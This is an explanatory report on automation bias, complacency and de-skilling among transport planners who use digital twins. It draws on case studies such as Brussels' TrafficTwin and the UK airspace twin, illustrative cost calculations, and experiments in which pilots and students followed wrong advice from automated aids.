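# Automation bias and de-skilling among transport planners who use digital twins

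## What transport digital twins recommend and who acts on it

A transport digital twin is a computer model of a real transport system, such as a motorway network, a rail line or a bus fleet, that uses data from that system to forecast it or to compare options for running it. Some twins only show the present state of the network, while others recommend an action, such as a diversion route, a lower speed limit or a new timetable. A twin that recommends actions is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person keeps the formal authority to decide. The spread of these twins raises the questions of whether the planners and engineers with that authority accept recommendations that their own training should tell them to reject, and whether relying on the twin erodes the skill they would need to notice.

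*Position Paper* (Pollick, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a short work on trust in teams that include a digital twin, found no universally accepted definition of the term. It did find a shared core, in which several data sources feed a virtual representation of a physical object or process. *Twinning for Decarbonisation*, a review of the technology for transport by CENSIS, Scotland's innovation centre for sensing, is stricter. It requires data to run in both directions, so that the model can send commands back to the real system. Some working twins would not meet that requirement. Three people interviewed for *Current Trends in Digital Twin Development, Maintenance, and Operation* (2023) had worked on twins with no direct connection to the real system, where staff transferred the data by hand. The return link matters less than the forecast for how planners behave, because a person who acts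 on a twin's recommendation also carries its output back to the real system.

An ordinary traffic model differs from a twin mainly in how often it meets fresh data. Engineers collect traffic counts, adjust the model until it reproduces them, and may then use it for years. A live twin repeats the adjustment continually. Guastella, Silva-Muñoz and colleagues, in *A Simulation Tool to Assess the Impact of Deviation Plans*, describe one for the Geneva motorway that receives vehicle counts, speeds and vehicle types every minute and corrects the simulated traffic to match. Its builders checked the fit with the GEH statistic, a standard measure in traffic engineering that compares a modelled hourly flow M with a counted flow C:

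GEH = √( 2(M − C)² / (M + C) )

A value below 5 passes. The threshold is loose, especially on small roads. A model passes if it estimates 1,150 vehicles an hour where counters record 1,000, or 155 on a side street where they record 100.

### From sensor to recommendation

To recommend an action, a digital twin collects sensor data, estimates the state of the whole network, forecasts what comes next, compares options and selects one. Each step uses the previous step's output without checking it, and the planner usually sees only the final recommendation.

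A broken traffic counter is fairly easy to spot, but a street that never had one looks like any other street on the map. TrafficTwin's *Closing Tunnel Louise* simulates the closure of a Brussels road tunnel in one direction or the other, in an area with twelve counting locations. According to the study, a good match at a counter is a local check and doesn't prove that the model has every street right. The study lists the comparison with the counters as unavailable for this run.

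From these counts, the software estimates how many vehicles use each road, where they started and where they are going. Many different sets of trips can produce the same counts, so a model can match every counter and still have the wrong trips passing through the tunnel. This error does no harm while the tunnel is open, but when it closes, drivers' destinations determine which streets they use instead. TrafficTwin can also run without calibrated data, and then it assigns every vehicle a random origin and destination.

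The forecast adds assumptions about behaviour. The Tunnel Louise simulation allows 40% of vehicles to reconsider their route on the way, but the share could be quite different on the first morning of a real closure. Physical predictions also contain errors. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on descending Boeing 737-800s, using a week of flights from July 2019. The twin's predicted rate of descent was wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for an industry-standard model. This is a large improvement, but a single line on a display would hide the remaining error, so the twin can generate a range of plausible flight paths.

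When the software compares options, it counts only the harms that its indicators measure. TrafficTwin's dashboard reports vehicle measures such as occupancy, density, waiting time and speed. The Tunnel Louise results leave out people walking, cycling or taking trams, as the study states. Averages can also hide larger delays on individual routes. The closures add only five or six seconds to the mean bus journey, but route 96 loses about 70 seconds in the worse direction. The simulator can also make a bad jam look milder than it is. If a vehicle finds no way round a closed road, it waits until the program deletes it after a preset time, and it then adds no further delay.

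The last step turns several indicators into one preferred option. In the Brussels figures, closing the tunnel towards the Bois de la Cambre raises total delay over the full day by 60.6%, against 43.9% for the closure towards the centre. But the centre-bound closure causes the sharper peak, with 5.7% of the road length congested in the worst quarter of an hour, against 5.2%. Which closure is worse depends on whether a city cares more about the full day or the peak. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) calls a twin that recommends options "prescriptive". When such a twin scores each option, its cost function determines how much each indicator counts. A planner who receives only the top-scoring option cannot tell that another weighting would have reversed the order.

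### Control within minutes, planning over years

Operators in control rooms decide within minutes. They open a diversion after a crash, hold a bus to even out the gaps between buses, or change speed limits, as on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. If the twin's advice was bad, a queue soon appears on the cameras, and the operator can often reverse the decision.

Planning works on a different timescale. Planners and their consultants prepare a programme of road closures, a timetable or a new junction, and a senior official, a board or a council approves it. Faults in temporary roadworks may appear on the first morning. Those in a new road may take a decade, by which time housing and fuel prices have changed and the planner has moved to another job. With so many possible causes, it is hard to trace a forecasting error to a step in the model. The rejected alternative is never built, so nobody learns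 how it would have performed.

Slow feedback matters because people correct their reliance on a system when they see it fail. Users of AI often rely on it too much at first, then rapidly lose trust when it underperforms, according to Pollick and colleagues. Control room operators can see a failure within a shift, but planners may never see one, so their early over-reliance could last for years. Operators also get hundreds of chances a year to compare their judgements with the results, while planners may get only a handful. Evidence from control rooms therefore applies only partly to planning.

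### Four roles for a twin

How much of a decision is left to people depends on the twin's role. Pollick and colleagues summarise a scheme by Agrawal and colleagues with four roles: observer, analyst, decision maker and action executor. When a tunnel closes, an observer shows where the queues are, an analyst works out how each diversion would affect them, a decision maker picks the diversion, and an action executor changes the signs and signals. People share these roles with the twin unless it is fully automated.

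A planner who uses a prescriptive twin still formally makes the decision. But if the twin has already generated and ranked the options, the planner's work may shrink to what Wilhelm and colleagues, in a literature review, call supervision, a passive role in which the person is responsible only for verification. To be useful, verification has to check the recommendation against evidence that does not come from the twin. Without that check, the planner is only signing off on what the twin recommends.

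### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Four projects give an idea of how far transport twins have come. They serve quite different purposes, and none yet gives planners or controllers recommendations in their daily work.

In August 2026, the Catalan government presented a €7.1 million digital twin of 326 km of roads around Barcelona. Watea (2026), in *Generalitat Launches Digital Twin for Barcelona's Roads*, reports that it will combine data from traffic counters, cameras, mobile devices and connected vehicles, on a network that more than 800,000 vehicles use each day. Staff would use it to simulate accidents, roadworks or bad weather before choosing a response. Ara's *The Government promotes a digital twin of the highway network in Barcelona* (2026) describes the twin as still to be created, despite the word "Launches" in Watea's headline. Servei Català de Trànsit's *Asistencia técnica del contrato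 de un gemelo digital* (2026), a tender notice from July, sought advisers to help oversee the twin's development, validation and piloting, with bids due on 9 September. Watea expects it to become operational over the next 36 months. The announced functions are prediction and simulation, and it is not yet clear whether the twin will also rank responses. It is meant to support both strategic and operational decisions, so planners and control staff would work from the same model.

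TrafficTwin is a pilot that already handles real planning questions. *TrafficTwin Introduction* (Guastella, Montero Porras and Bontempi, 2025) describes a twelve-month project with Brussels Mobilité (the regional transport administration), Parking Brussels and the municipality of Ixelles. TrafficTwin has since added case studies for the Walloon city of Namur, including traffic-light programs and a pedestrianisation plan. The user draws the closure and the diversion, and the software simulates traffic with and without them but does not recommend a plan. The 2025 version read its traffic data from static files. This places it near the bottom of the scale in *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026), where a "standalone" twin has no live link to the real system.

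In the Ixelles test case, Guastella and colleagues first drew a diversion that let drivers turn left, then a second that forbade it, because left turns could cause congestion on minor streets nearby. Skill mattered here, because that concern came from people who had thought about the neighbourhood. They also write that experts can assess the results "without any technical knowledge about the functioning of the simulation tool". This makes the tool easier to use, but a user without that knowledge is less likely to suspect that simulated vehicles are vanishing from a jam.

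TransiT, a British research hub led by Heriot-Watt University and the University of Glasgow, works on the longest-term planning problem, which is how to decarbonise transport quickly, safely and cheaply. UKRI's *Hub will pioneer use of digital twins to decarbonise transport* reports a £46 million investment from a public research council and 67 partners, and describes twins that test scenarios on real-world data and send solutions back. The hub is still at the research stage. TransiT's *Federated Digital Twin Demonstrator* describes a platform being built to link separate twins, and lists tests across air, road, rail and sea as a next step.

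The UK airspace twin has much richer data, including records of more than 20 million flights and a live feed. NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, built it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The twin is used to train and test AI agents, here programs that issue instructions to simulated aircraft, and does not advise controllers. In trials in January and August 2025, assessors marked the agents much as they mark trainee controllers, and one agent went from "Unsatisfactory" on all four competencies to "Satisfactory" on three. Pepper and colleagues say live deployment is beyond the scope of their work. In January 2026 a live shadow trial, in which an agent handles a copy of real traffic without affecting it, was still an aim, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). NATS (2026) reports that a platform built on the twin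 helped to assess trainee controllers in autumn 2025. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes advice to working controllers as a possible later use.

Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that when the developers showed the twin to air traffic controllers, the controllers sometimes objected that an aircraft would not have entered at that point or that a sector had the wrong shape. They could tell because they knew the airspace from working it. Someone who had learned the job mainly from the twin might have had nothing to compare it with.

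### A closed tunnel and a school

In a hypothetical case, a city closes a road tunnel for three weeks of repairs. Its digital twin recommends the diversion with the lowest average delay, which runs along a quiet street with a primary school. The twin contains roads, signals and vehicle counts but no schools or pedestrians, so it counts the street as spare capacity. The school is on the ordinary city map, and the planner who must approve the route is trained to look for it.

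If the planner approves the twin's recommended route without opening the map, she makes a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation although evidence against it was available. Suppose instead that she drew the route herself and used the twin to look for problems. It flags a low bridge and a delayed bus, and she assumes the list is complete. If she misses the school because the twin didn't flag it, she makes an omission error. Automation bias is the tendency behind both errors, to use a system's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. A bad decision alone does not prove automation bias, because she might have seen the school, considered it, and wrongly judged three weeks of traffic acceptable.

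Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, whether or not an error results. Suppose a planner stops checking the twin's diversions against a map after the last forty were sound. That may be a reasonable use of her time for a route through an industrial estate. Where children walk to school, a five-minute map check takes little time compared with the harm it could prevent. Rerunning the twin with heavier traffic would not help, because the second run would also leave out the school.

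Accepting this route is over-reliance. If she rejects the next recommendation after an angry public meeting, even though it is sound, that is under-reliance. Calibrated trust would match the twin's reliability in each situation, so it might be high for queues on main roads with good traffic counts and low for anything that involves pedestrians. The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that users put into effect, does not distinguish between these cases. A city that adopts 95 out of 100 recommended diversions may have an excellent twin, or planners who no longer check its recommendations.

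De-skilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, or never acquiring it because a system does the work. After ten years of approving routes, the planner may no longer think to ask who uses a street on foot. A colleague who joined last year may never have drawn a diversion. Unlike a complacent planner, who would find the school once she looked, a de-skilled planner could have the map open and not know what to look for. Either might be slow to discover the mistake, because the street's counters could record smooth traffic, the twin would recalibrate on those counts, and a near miss at the school crossing would enter no dataset unless somebody reported it.

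## Why people accept advice without checking and why unused skills fade

Most theories about why people accept automated advice come from studies of pilots, plant operators and auditors, who worked with it long before transport planners had digital twins. The theories differ on whether the cause is misplaced trust, competing demands on a busy person's attention, or loss of practice. People who don't check may also have correctly judged that checking isn't worth their time.

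### Four stages of automation

The tasks a person stops doing depend on which part of the work the machine takes over. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The stages roughly match the four roles a twin can have, from observer to action executor.

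Each stage gives planners a different kind of practice. Planners who no longer go out to count traffic know the streets less well, and those who no longer estimate the effect of a closure may lose their sense of how large the answer should be. When the digital twin supplies a diversion, they have no reason to think of another. They lose little practice when the last stage is automated, because contractors used to put out the signs.

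Kaber and Endsley's finer scheme of ten levels separates generating options from selecting one (reprinted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of research on complacency). In "decision support", the person and the computer both generate options and the person selects one. In a "rigid system", only the computer generates options, and the person can only choose from its list. An office could move from decision support to a rigid system without any change to the software if its planners stopped drawing their own routes. In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm from automation failures increases mainly when automation goes from analysis to recommendation.

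### Trust without much evidence

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is over-reliance, from disuse, which is neglect or under-reliance. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on people's performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. A transport agency would be abusing automation in this sense if it bought a digital twin to speed up approvals and gave planners no time to examine the plans.

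False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rare the real problem is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a twin screens 1,000 diversions, of which 10 are dangerous. If it flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones, only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms are real. Planners who learn from experience to ignore the alarms will also miss the nine dangerous diversions that the twin caught.

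*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, notes that operators often under-use automated aids and also rely on them too much. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students could hand one of two simple tasks to an automated aid. Only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% under a high workload, yet use did not fall after the aid failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid the whole time it was failing.

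Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on as well as on trust. Trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand fully, because trust then takes the place of understanding.

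According to Lee and See, trust can be too coarse as well as too high or too low. A planner whose trust has low "functional specificity" trusts every part of the twin equally, so if its output shows no problem for pedestrians, she believes that as readily as its forecast of queues. If her trust has low "temporal specificity", it stays the same even on a morning when half the traffic counters are down.

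People base their trust in a system on how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Planners get little information about performance because their feedback is slow, so their trust would have to rest on the other two or on reputation. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Planners might trust a digital twin in the same way if a ministry has bought it and it has passed a calibration test. Trust that rests on a single basis also tends to be fragile, so one well-publicised failure could turn over-reliance into under-reliance.

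Personality seems to be a poor predictor of who will stop checking. In a 1993 study that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of "complacency potential" detected 53.4% of failures in automation of constant reliability, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system. But in a later experiment with 40 students, reported by Gawron, high scorers were worse at monitoring. Given these mixed results, an agency couldn't rely on hiring sceptics to solve the problem.

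### Competition for attention

A busy planner can fail to check a digital twin's output even when she doesn't particularly trust it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention from the one the machine is handling to those that nobody else will do.

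*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises the experiments behind this account. Participants who also had manual tasks monitored the automation worst when its reliability was high and constant. When participants had only the automated task to watch, its reliability did not affect complacency. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed failures had looked less at the automated task. Complacency persisted even when researchers moved that task to the centre of the screen.

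On this theory, a planner is most likely to approve a bad diversion when she is also preparing for a public inquiry. An agency that cut its planning staff because the digital twin saved time would put its remaining planners in this position more often.

The evidence on workload is mixed. In a 1972 study by Sinaiko, quoted in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Riley's students, by contrast, used their aid more under pressure. Perhaps people under pressure rely on whichever they trust more, themselves or the machine. If so, an experienced planner might do the job herself during a busy week, while a new colleague might accept whatever the twin recommends.

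A check can also fail because the person doing it isn't paying attention. Bainbridge mentions the old method of making operators keep a log so that they would watch the instruments, and points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A planner can likewise open the map and tick the box on the approval form without noticing the school.

### Loss of practice

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants in which automation ran the process and people took over when something went wrong. Designers automated what they could and left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct. Because physical skill fades without use, an experienced operator who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner when the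 plant is already behaving abnormally and they have to take over.

Planners depend on the mental skills that Bainbridge describes, though not the manual ones. People recall knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In a planning office, the same problem could take years to appear. A twin may look safe at first because the planners who check it learned their trade without one, so a trial in those years would be weak evidence of how well their successors would check it.

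Bainbridge writes that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". She wonders whether people might learn less from a very good display than from a clumsy one, because they remember better what they have had to think about. The systems that fail least often may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely deal with failures in everyday work.

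Bainbridge's operators had seconds or minutes to respond, whereas planners usually have days. That weakens the comparison, and Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A planner who has forgotten details of junction design can look them up, but extra time doesn't help with a question she no longer thinks to ask.

Arnold and Sutton's theory of technology dominance (1998) began with auditors, who, like planners, still formally make the decisions. According to the theory, the risk is greatest when a novice uses an aid that is more expert than they are, because the novice can't tell when it is wrong. The theory also proposes, according to TheorizeIt, a wiki of information systems theories, that continued use of an aid is linked to de-skilling in the area it covers, and that broad, long-term use slows the growth of knowledge in the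 whole field.

The last proposition goes further than Bainbridge. If every city took its diversions from the same twin, fewer planners would devise solutions that its developers had not thought of, and later versions would have fewer new ideas to draw on. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2023), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, argue that advances in design have worsened some of the original weaknesses and eroded some of the benefits. However, in a dissertation on more than 4,900 transactions at an organisation that used a decision aid, Williams found that people relied less on the aid when its software agent was more complex. Williams interprets the results as support for the theory, but they also suggest that planners might resist a very elaborate twin more than a simple one.

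Some skills are not worth keeping. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) accept the erosion of obsolete skills as a trade-off for technology's benefits and worry only about losing essential expertise. Few planners need to assign traffic to a network by hand, but they still need to know which streets children use. An office that loses both skills may not notice which one it needed until the digital twin gets something wrong.

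### When a check pays

Most of these theories treat a missing check as a fault. A short calculation shows when skipping it is reasonable. Let r be the chance that the twin's advice is right, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss from a wrong plan, and c the cost of a check. If finding the error avoids the whole loss, a planner should check when

(1 − r) × d × L > c

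The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that the twin is right 98% of the time, a wrong plan costs €40,000 and a check costs €400 in staff time. A planner who would find 80% of errors prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 40,000 = €640 per check. That is €240 more than the check costs, so she should check. A colleague who would find only 40% of errors prevents an average loss of €320, which is €80 less than the check costs, so it is rational for him to skip it. The break-even point is d = 0.5, where a planner would find half of the errors.

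De-skilling can therefore sustain itself. A planner who skips checks gets less practice, finds fewer errors when she does look, and so has less reason to look next time. This can happen even if she is never lazy or too trusting. An improvement in the twin can start the same process. If r rises to 0.99, even the planner who finds 80% of errors saves an average of only €320 per check, which is less than the check costs.

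Skipping checks still loses the agency money. Without checks, errors cost an average of €800 per plan. With a skilled planner checking, the total is €560: €400 for the check and €160 for the errors she misses. Once her detection rate has fallen to 40%, the total with checking is €880, so skipping the check is cheaper, but each plan still costs €240 more than it did when the office had the skill. The formula leaves out this loss because it counts only a check's value for the current plan, and checking also keeps the planner in practice for later plans.

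The effort of checking affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected less, as one would expect if they overestimated r. Checking can also take more work than the aid saves. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

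The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a planner checks a sound plan and rejects it. Suppose she does this to 5% of sound plans, and each mistake costs €5,000 in delay and redesign. The average cost is 0.98 × 0.05 × 5,000 = €245 per check, which reduces her €640 benefit to €395, just below the cost of checking.

Clustered errors have the opposite effect. An average of two errors in 100 plans might mean that the twin is always right on main roads and wrong in two of the ten plans that run past schools. On those ten plans r is 0.8, and even the planner who finds only 40% of errors prevents an average loss of €3,200 per check. On the other 90, a check is not worth €400. A rule to check every plan, or none, ignores this difference. But checking selectively requires somebody who knows where the twin tends to fail, which is the specific kind of trust that Lee and See describe.

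The planner's department pays for the check, but residents and bus passengers may bear most of the cost of a bad diversion. If the department counts only €10,000 of the €40,000 loss, even its best planner appears to prevent just €160 in losses per check. Skipping the check then saves the department money at the public's expense.

### How often an ideal planner would check

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not by itself show that someone was complacent. Even an ideal operator with many instruments checks each one only as often as is worthwhile, and a failure can occur between checks. Researchers therefore have to specify how often an ideal operator would check before they call anyone complacent. Merritt and colleagues similarly call it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from an error, because this defines complacency by the result it supposedly causes.

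With these invented figures, anyone who judged by outcomes alone would blame the wrong planner. The planner who finds 40% of errors isn't complacent if he approves a bad plan unchecked, because a check was unlikely to be worthwhile. His colleague who finds 80% is complacent if she skips the check, even if the plan turns out to be fine.

One reply is to measure attention directly, as the eye-tracking studies do. This removes the circularity but doesn't establish how few looks are too few. Another is to calculate the ideal amount of monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. By this standard, participants in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation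 monitored less efficiently, which looks like complacency. But they became more efficient over time, which, according to the paper, does not fit a complacency explanation.

How often an operator should check a system depends on the model's assumptions. In the checking formula, a more reliable system needs fewer checks, but in the flight model, reliability doesn't change the best strategy. Two researchers using different models could therefore watch the same operator and disagree about whether she was complacent.

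Planners receive recommendations one at a time, and an agency can record whether anyone examined each one, which is simpler than tracking a pilot's glances. Estimating r and d is harder because planners get little feedback. An agency could measure d by planting faulty plans among the real ones, but Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

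Moray's objection is weaker when checking takes almost no effort. If the city map is already open on the next screen, c is close to zero, and a planner who doesn't look at a diversion past houses and schools falls short of any plausible ideal.

### The case for deference

A planner who checks carefully may still do harm if she overrules a system that is better than she is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a twin picks the better of two diversions 98% of the time and an experienced planner, working alone, does so 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, their choices will differ in 11.6% of closures. Only the twin will be right in 9.8% of all closures, and only the planner in 1.8%. If she insists on her own choice whenever they differ, she will be wrong in those cases more than five times as often as she is right.

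The planner's experience doesn't change this, since the 90% already includes it. A needless override harms the people stuck in the extra traffic as much as a bad recommendation does, even if nobody investigates the override. On this view, an office is better off losing the habit of overruling the twin, because requiring a planner to approve every diversion adds delay at best and replaces good plans with poorer ones at worst.

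Bainbridge supplies much of the reasoning, although she meant it as a criticism of how designers divide work between people and computers. When designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, consider more factors and apply more exact criteria. Nobody can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, so the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if the agency installed the computer to make up for inadequate human judgement, it is unclear why that judgement should decide which results to accept.

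The argument may not hold when the planner knows something the twin does not. A success rate of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 that the recommendation is right. To reverse those odds, her evidence must be more than 49 times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. Her ordinary disagreement is only nine times as likely, because she is right 90% of the time and wrong 10%. A primary school on the diversion could be strong enough evidence if the twin doesn't include schools and sound diversions rarely run past one. She can find the school without repeating the traffic simulation, so she can do the task that Bainbridge called impossible.

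The 98% figure also depends on what counts as right. If the agency scores the twin on vehicle delay, a diversion past the school counts as a success, so planners can't use the success rate to decide whether to defer to the twin on children's safety. An agency would need separate success rates for different kinds of streets and road users.

Where a digital twin lacks data, an office can safely defer to it only if it has planners who know what is missing and can recognise when it matters. An office that has deferred to its twin for ten years may have few such planners left.

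## Experiments in which pilots, plant operators, doctors and officials received wrong advice

Psychologists can test directly whether trained people notice bad advice. They give participants an aid that is usually right, make it fail a few times, and leave the correct answer visible on another instrument. The participants in the best-known experiments were pilots, students, plant crews, doctors and civil servants, not transport planners. But some of these experiments include a group that worked without the aid, so researchers can tell whether people would have found the right answer by themselves, which a planning office can seldom find out.

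### In the cockpit

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. When they described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. If an agency investigates a bad diversion by asking the planner what she checked, it could therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

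Mosier and colleagues also varied how much the pilots had to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This may be because careful people both check more and feel more responsible.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both kinds of error among people using an imperfect aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students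 knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (The report's discussion implies a somewhat lower figure than 2.44, but 2.44 fits the total scores.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

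Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result as a warning about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid was right far more often than it was wrong, so its help outweighed the harm.

The scores allow a rough estimate of how often an aid can be wrong before people are better off without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, it raised the students' success rate from 82% to 94%, a gain of 12.7 percentage points before rounding. On the other 12 events, students with the aid were right 47% of the time. The totals imply that students without it were right about 99% of the time, so the aid cost 51.6 points. If w is the share of wrong advice, gains and losses balance when

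(1 − w) × 12.7 = w × 51.6

which gives w ≈ 0.20. This assumes that people would behave in the same way at other error rates. They would probably grow warier of a worse aid, so the true limit may be higher. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite earlier work that puts it at a reliability of 70–75%, or 25–30% wrong advice.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful. If a mistake on a wrongly advised event does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 2.4%. A digital twin that is wrong on one diversion in 50 could be close to that limit if its errors put children at risk and its correct advice saves each driver a minute.

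The students underestimated the aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of the wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). Those who estimated that more of its instructions were wrong followed fewer of them, but perhaps only because they had noticed more of the errors.

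### In a simulated life-support plant

In the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students ran the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. They had completed a practice session of four and a half hours and passed a test on how to find each fault. When an alarm came on, they had to work out which valve, sensor or mixer had failed and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

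Fourteen students worked without a diagnostic aid, and the other 42 each had one of three versions. The simplest named the fault, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out the steps once the student confirmed. The researchers warned everyone with an aid to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong.

Of the 42 students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. So most of the 18 probably had the skill to diagnose it but did not use it because of the aid. On the earlier faults, the aid had raised correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for the unaided group.

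Only seven of the 18 had stopped checking. Participants had to click on a reading to see it, so the computer logged what each of them opened. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the numbers didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

In the second experiment, with 88 new students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the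 evidence contradicted the aid and accepted the diagnosis anyway, without giving a clear reason.

Bainbridge had warned that operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were. An agency that treated a record of checks as proof of verification would have cleared 11 of the 18 students in the first experiment.

Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start of the session. Those who had seen the failure regained trust slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses, but kept checking almost everything. Bahner and colleagues, who had used this kind of failure in training, found error rates between 21% and 75% with similar aids. A planner whose digital twin makes errors that surface only after years is in the same position as the students who had never seen a failure.

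Students also checked less when checking took more effort, as the calculation of when a check is worth making would predict. In the first experiment, they made 97.6% of the necessary checks when a fault needed only two readings, and 91.1% when they also had to operate the controls to tell two faults apart. Students whose aid carried out the repair steps were the most likely to skip this extra work.

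### How much the aid does

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an aid's errors are more dangerous when it recommends a response as well as identifying the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft that the advice did not fit. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. In the life-support plant, however, error rates were similar for all three versions of the aid: 43% with diagnosis alone, 50% with recommended actions and 36% with automatic repair.

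Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a meta-analysis that members of the team published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. Its main finding was that people with more automation did better while it worked and worse when it failed. This has become known as the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

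The meta-analysis measured this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A value of +1 would mean that every step towards more automation improved performance. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a failure. In experiments comparing aids that only analyse with aids that also select an action, the figures were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a failure. The −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, one of them the life-support study, so it is weak support for a general rule that agencies should not let a digital twin recommend actions.

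In these averages, "failure" also meant only that the automation stopped working altogether and people had to do the task by hand. For a planning office, the equivalent would be a week with the twin offline. The meta-analysis counted acceptance of wrong advice separately, as a loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what the system is doing). Situation awareness also fell with more automation, but the correlation was −0.29 and several studies found no effect.

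Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, but the expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

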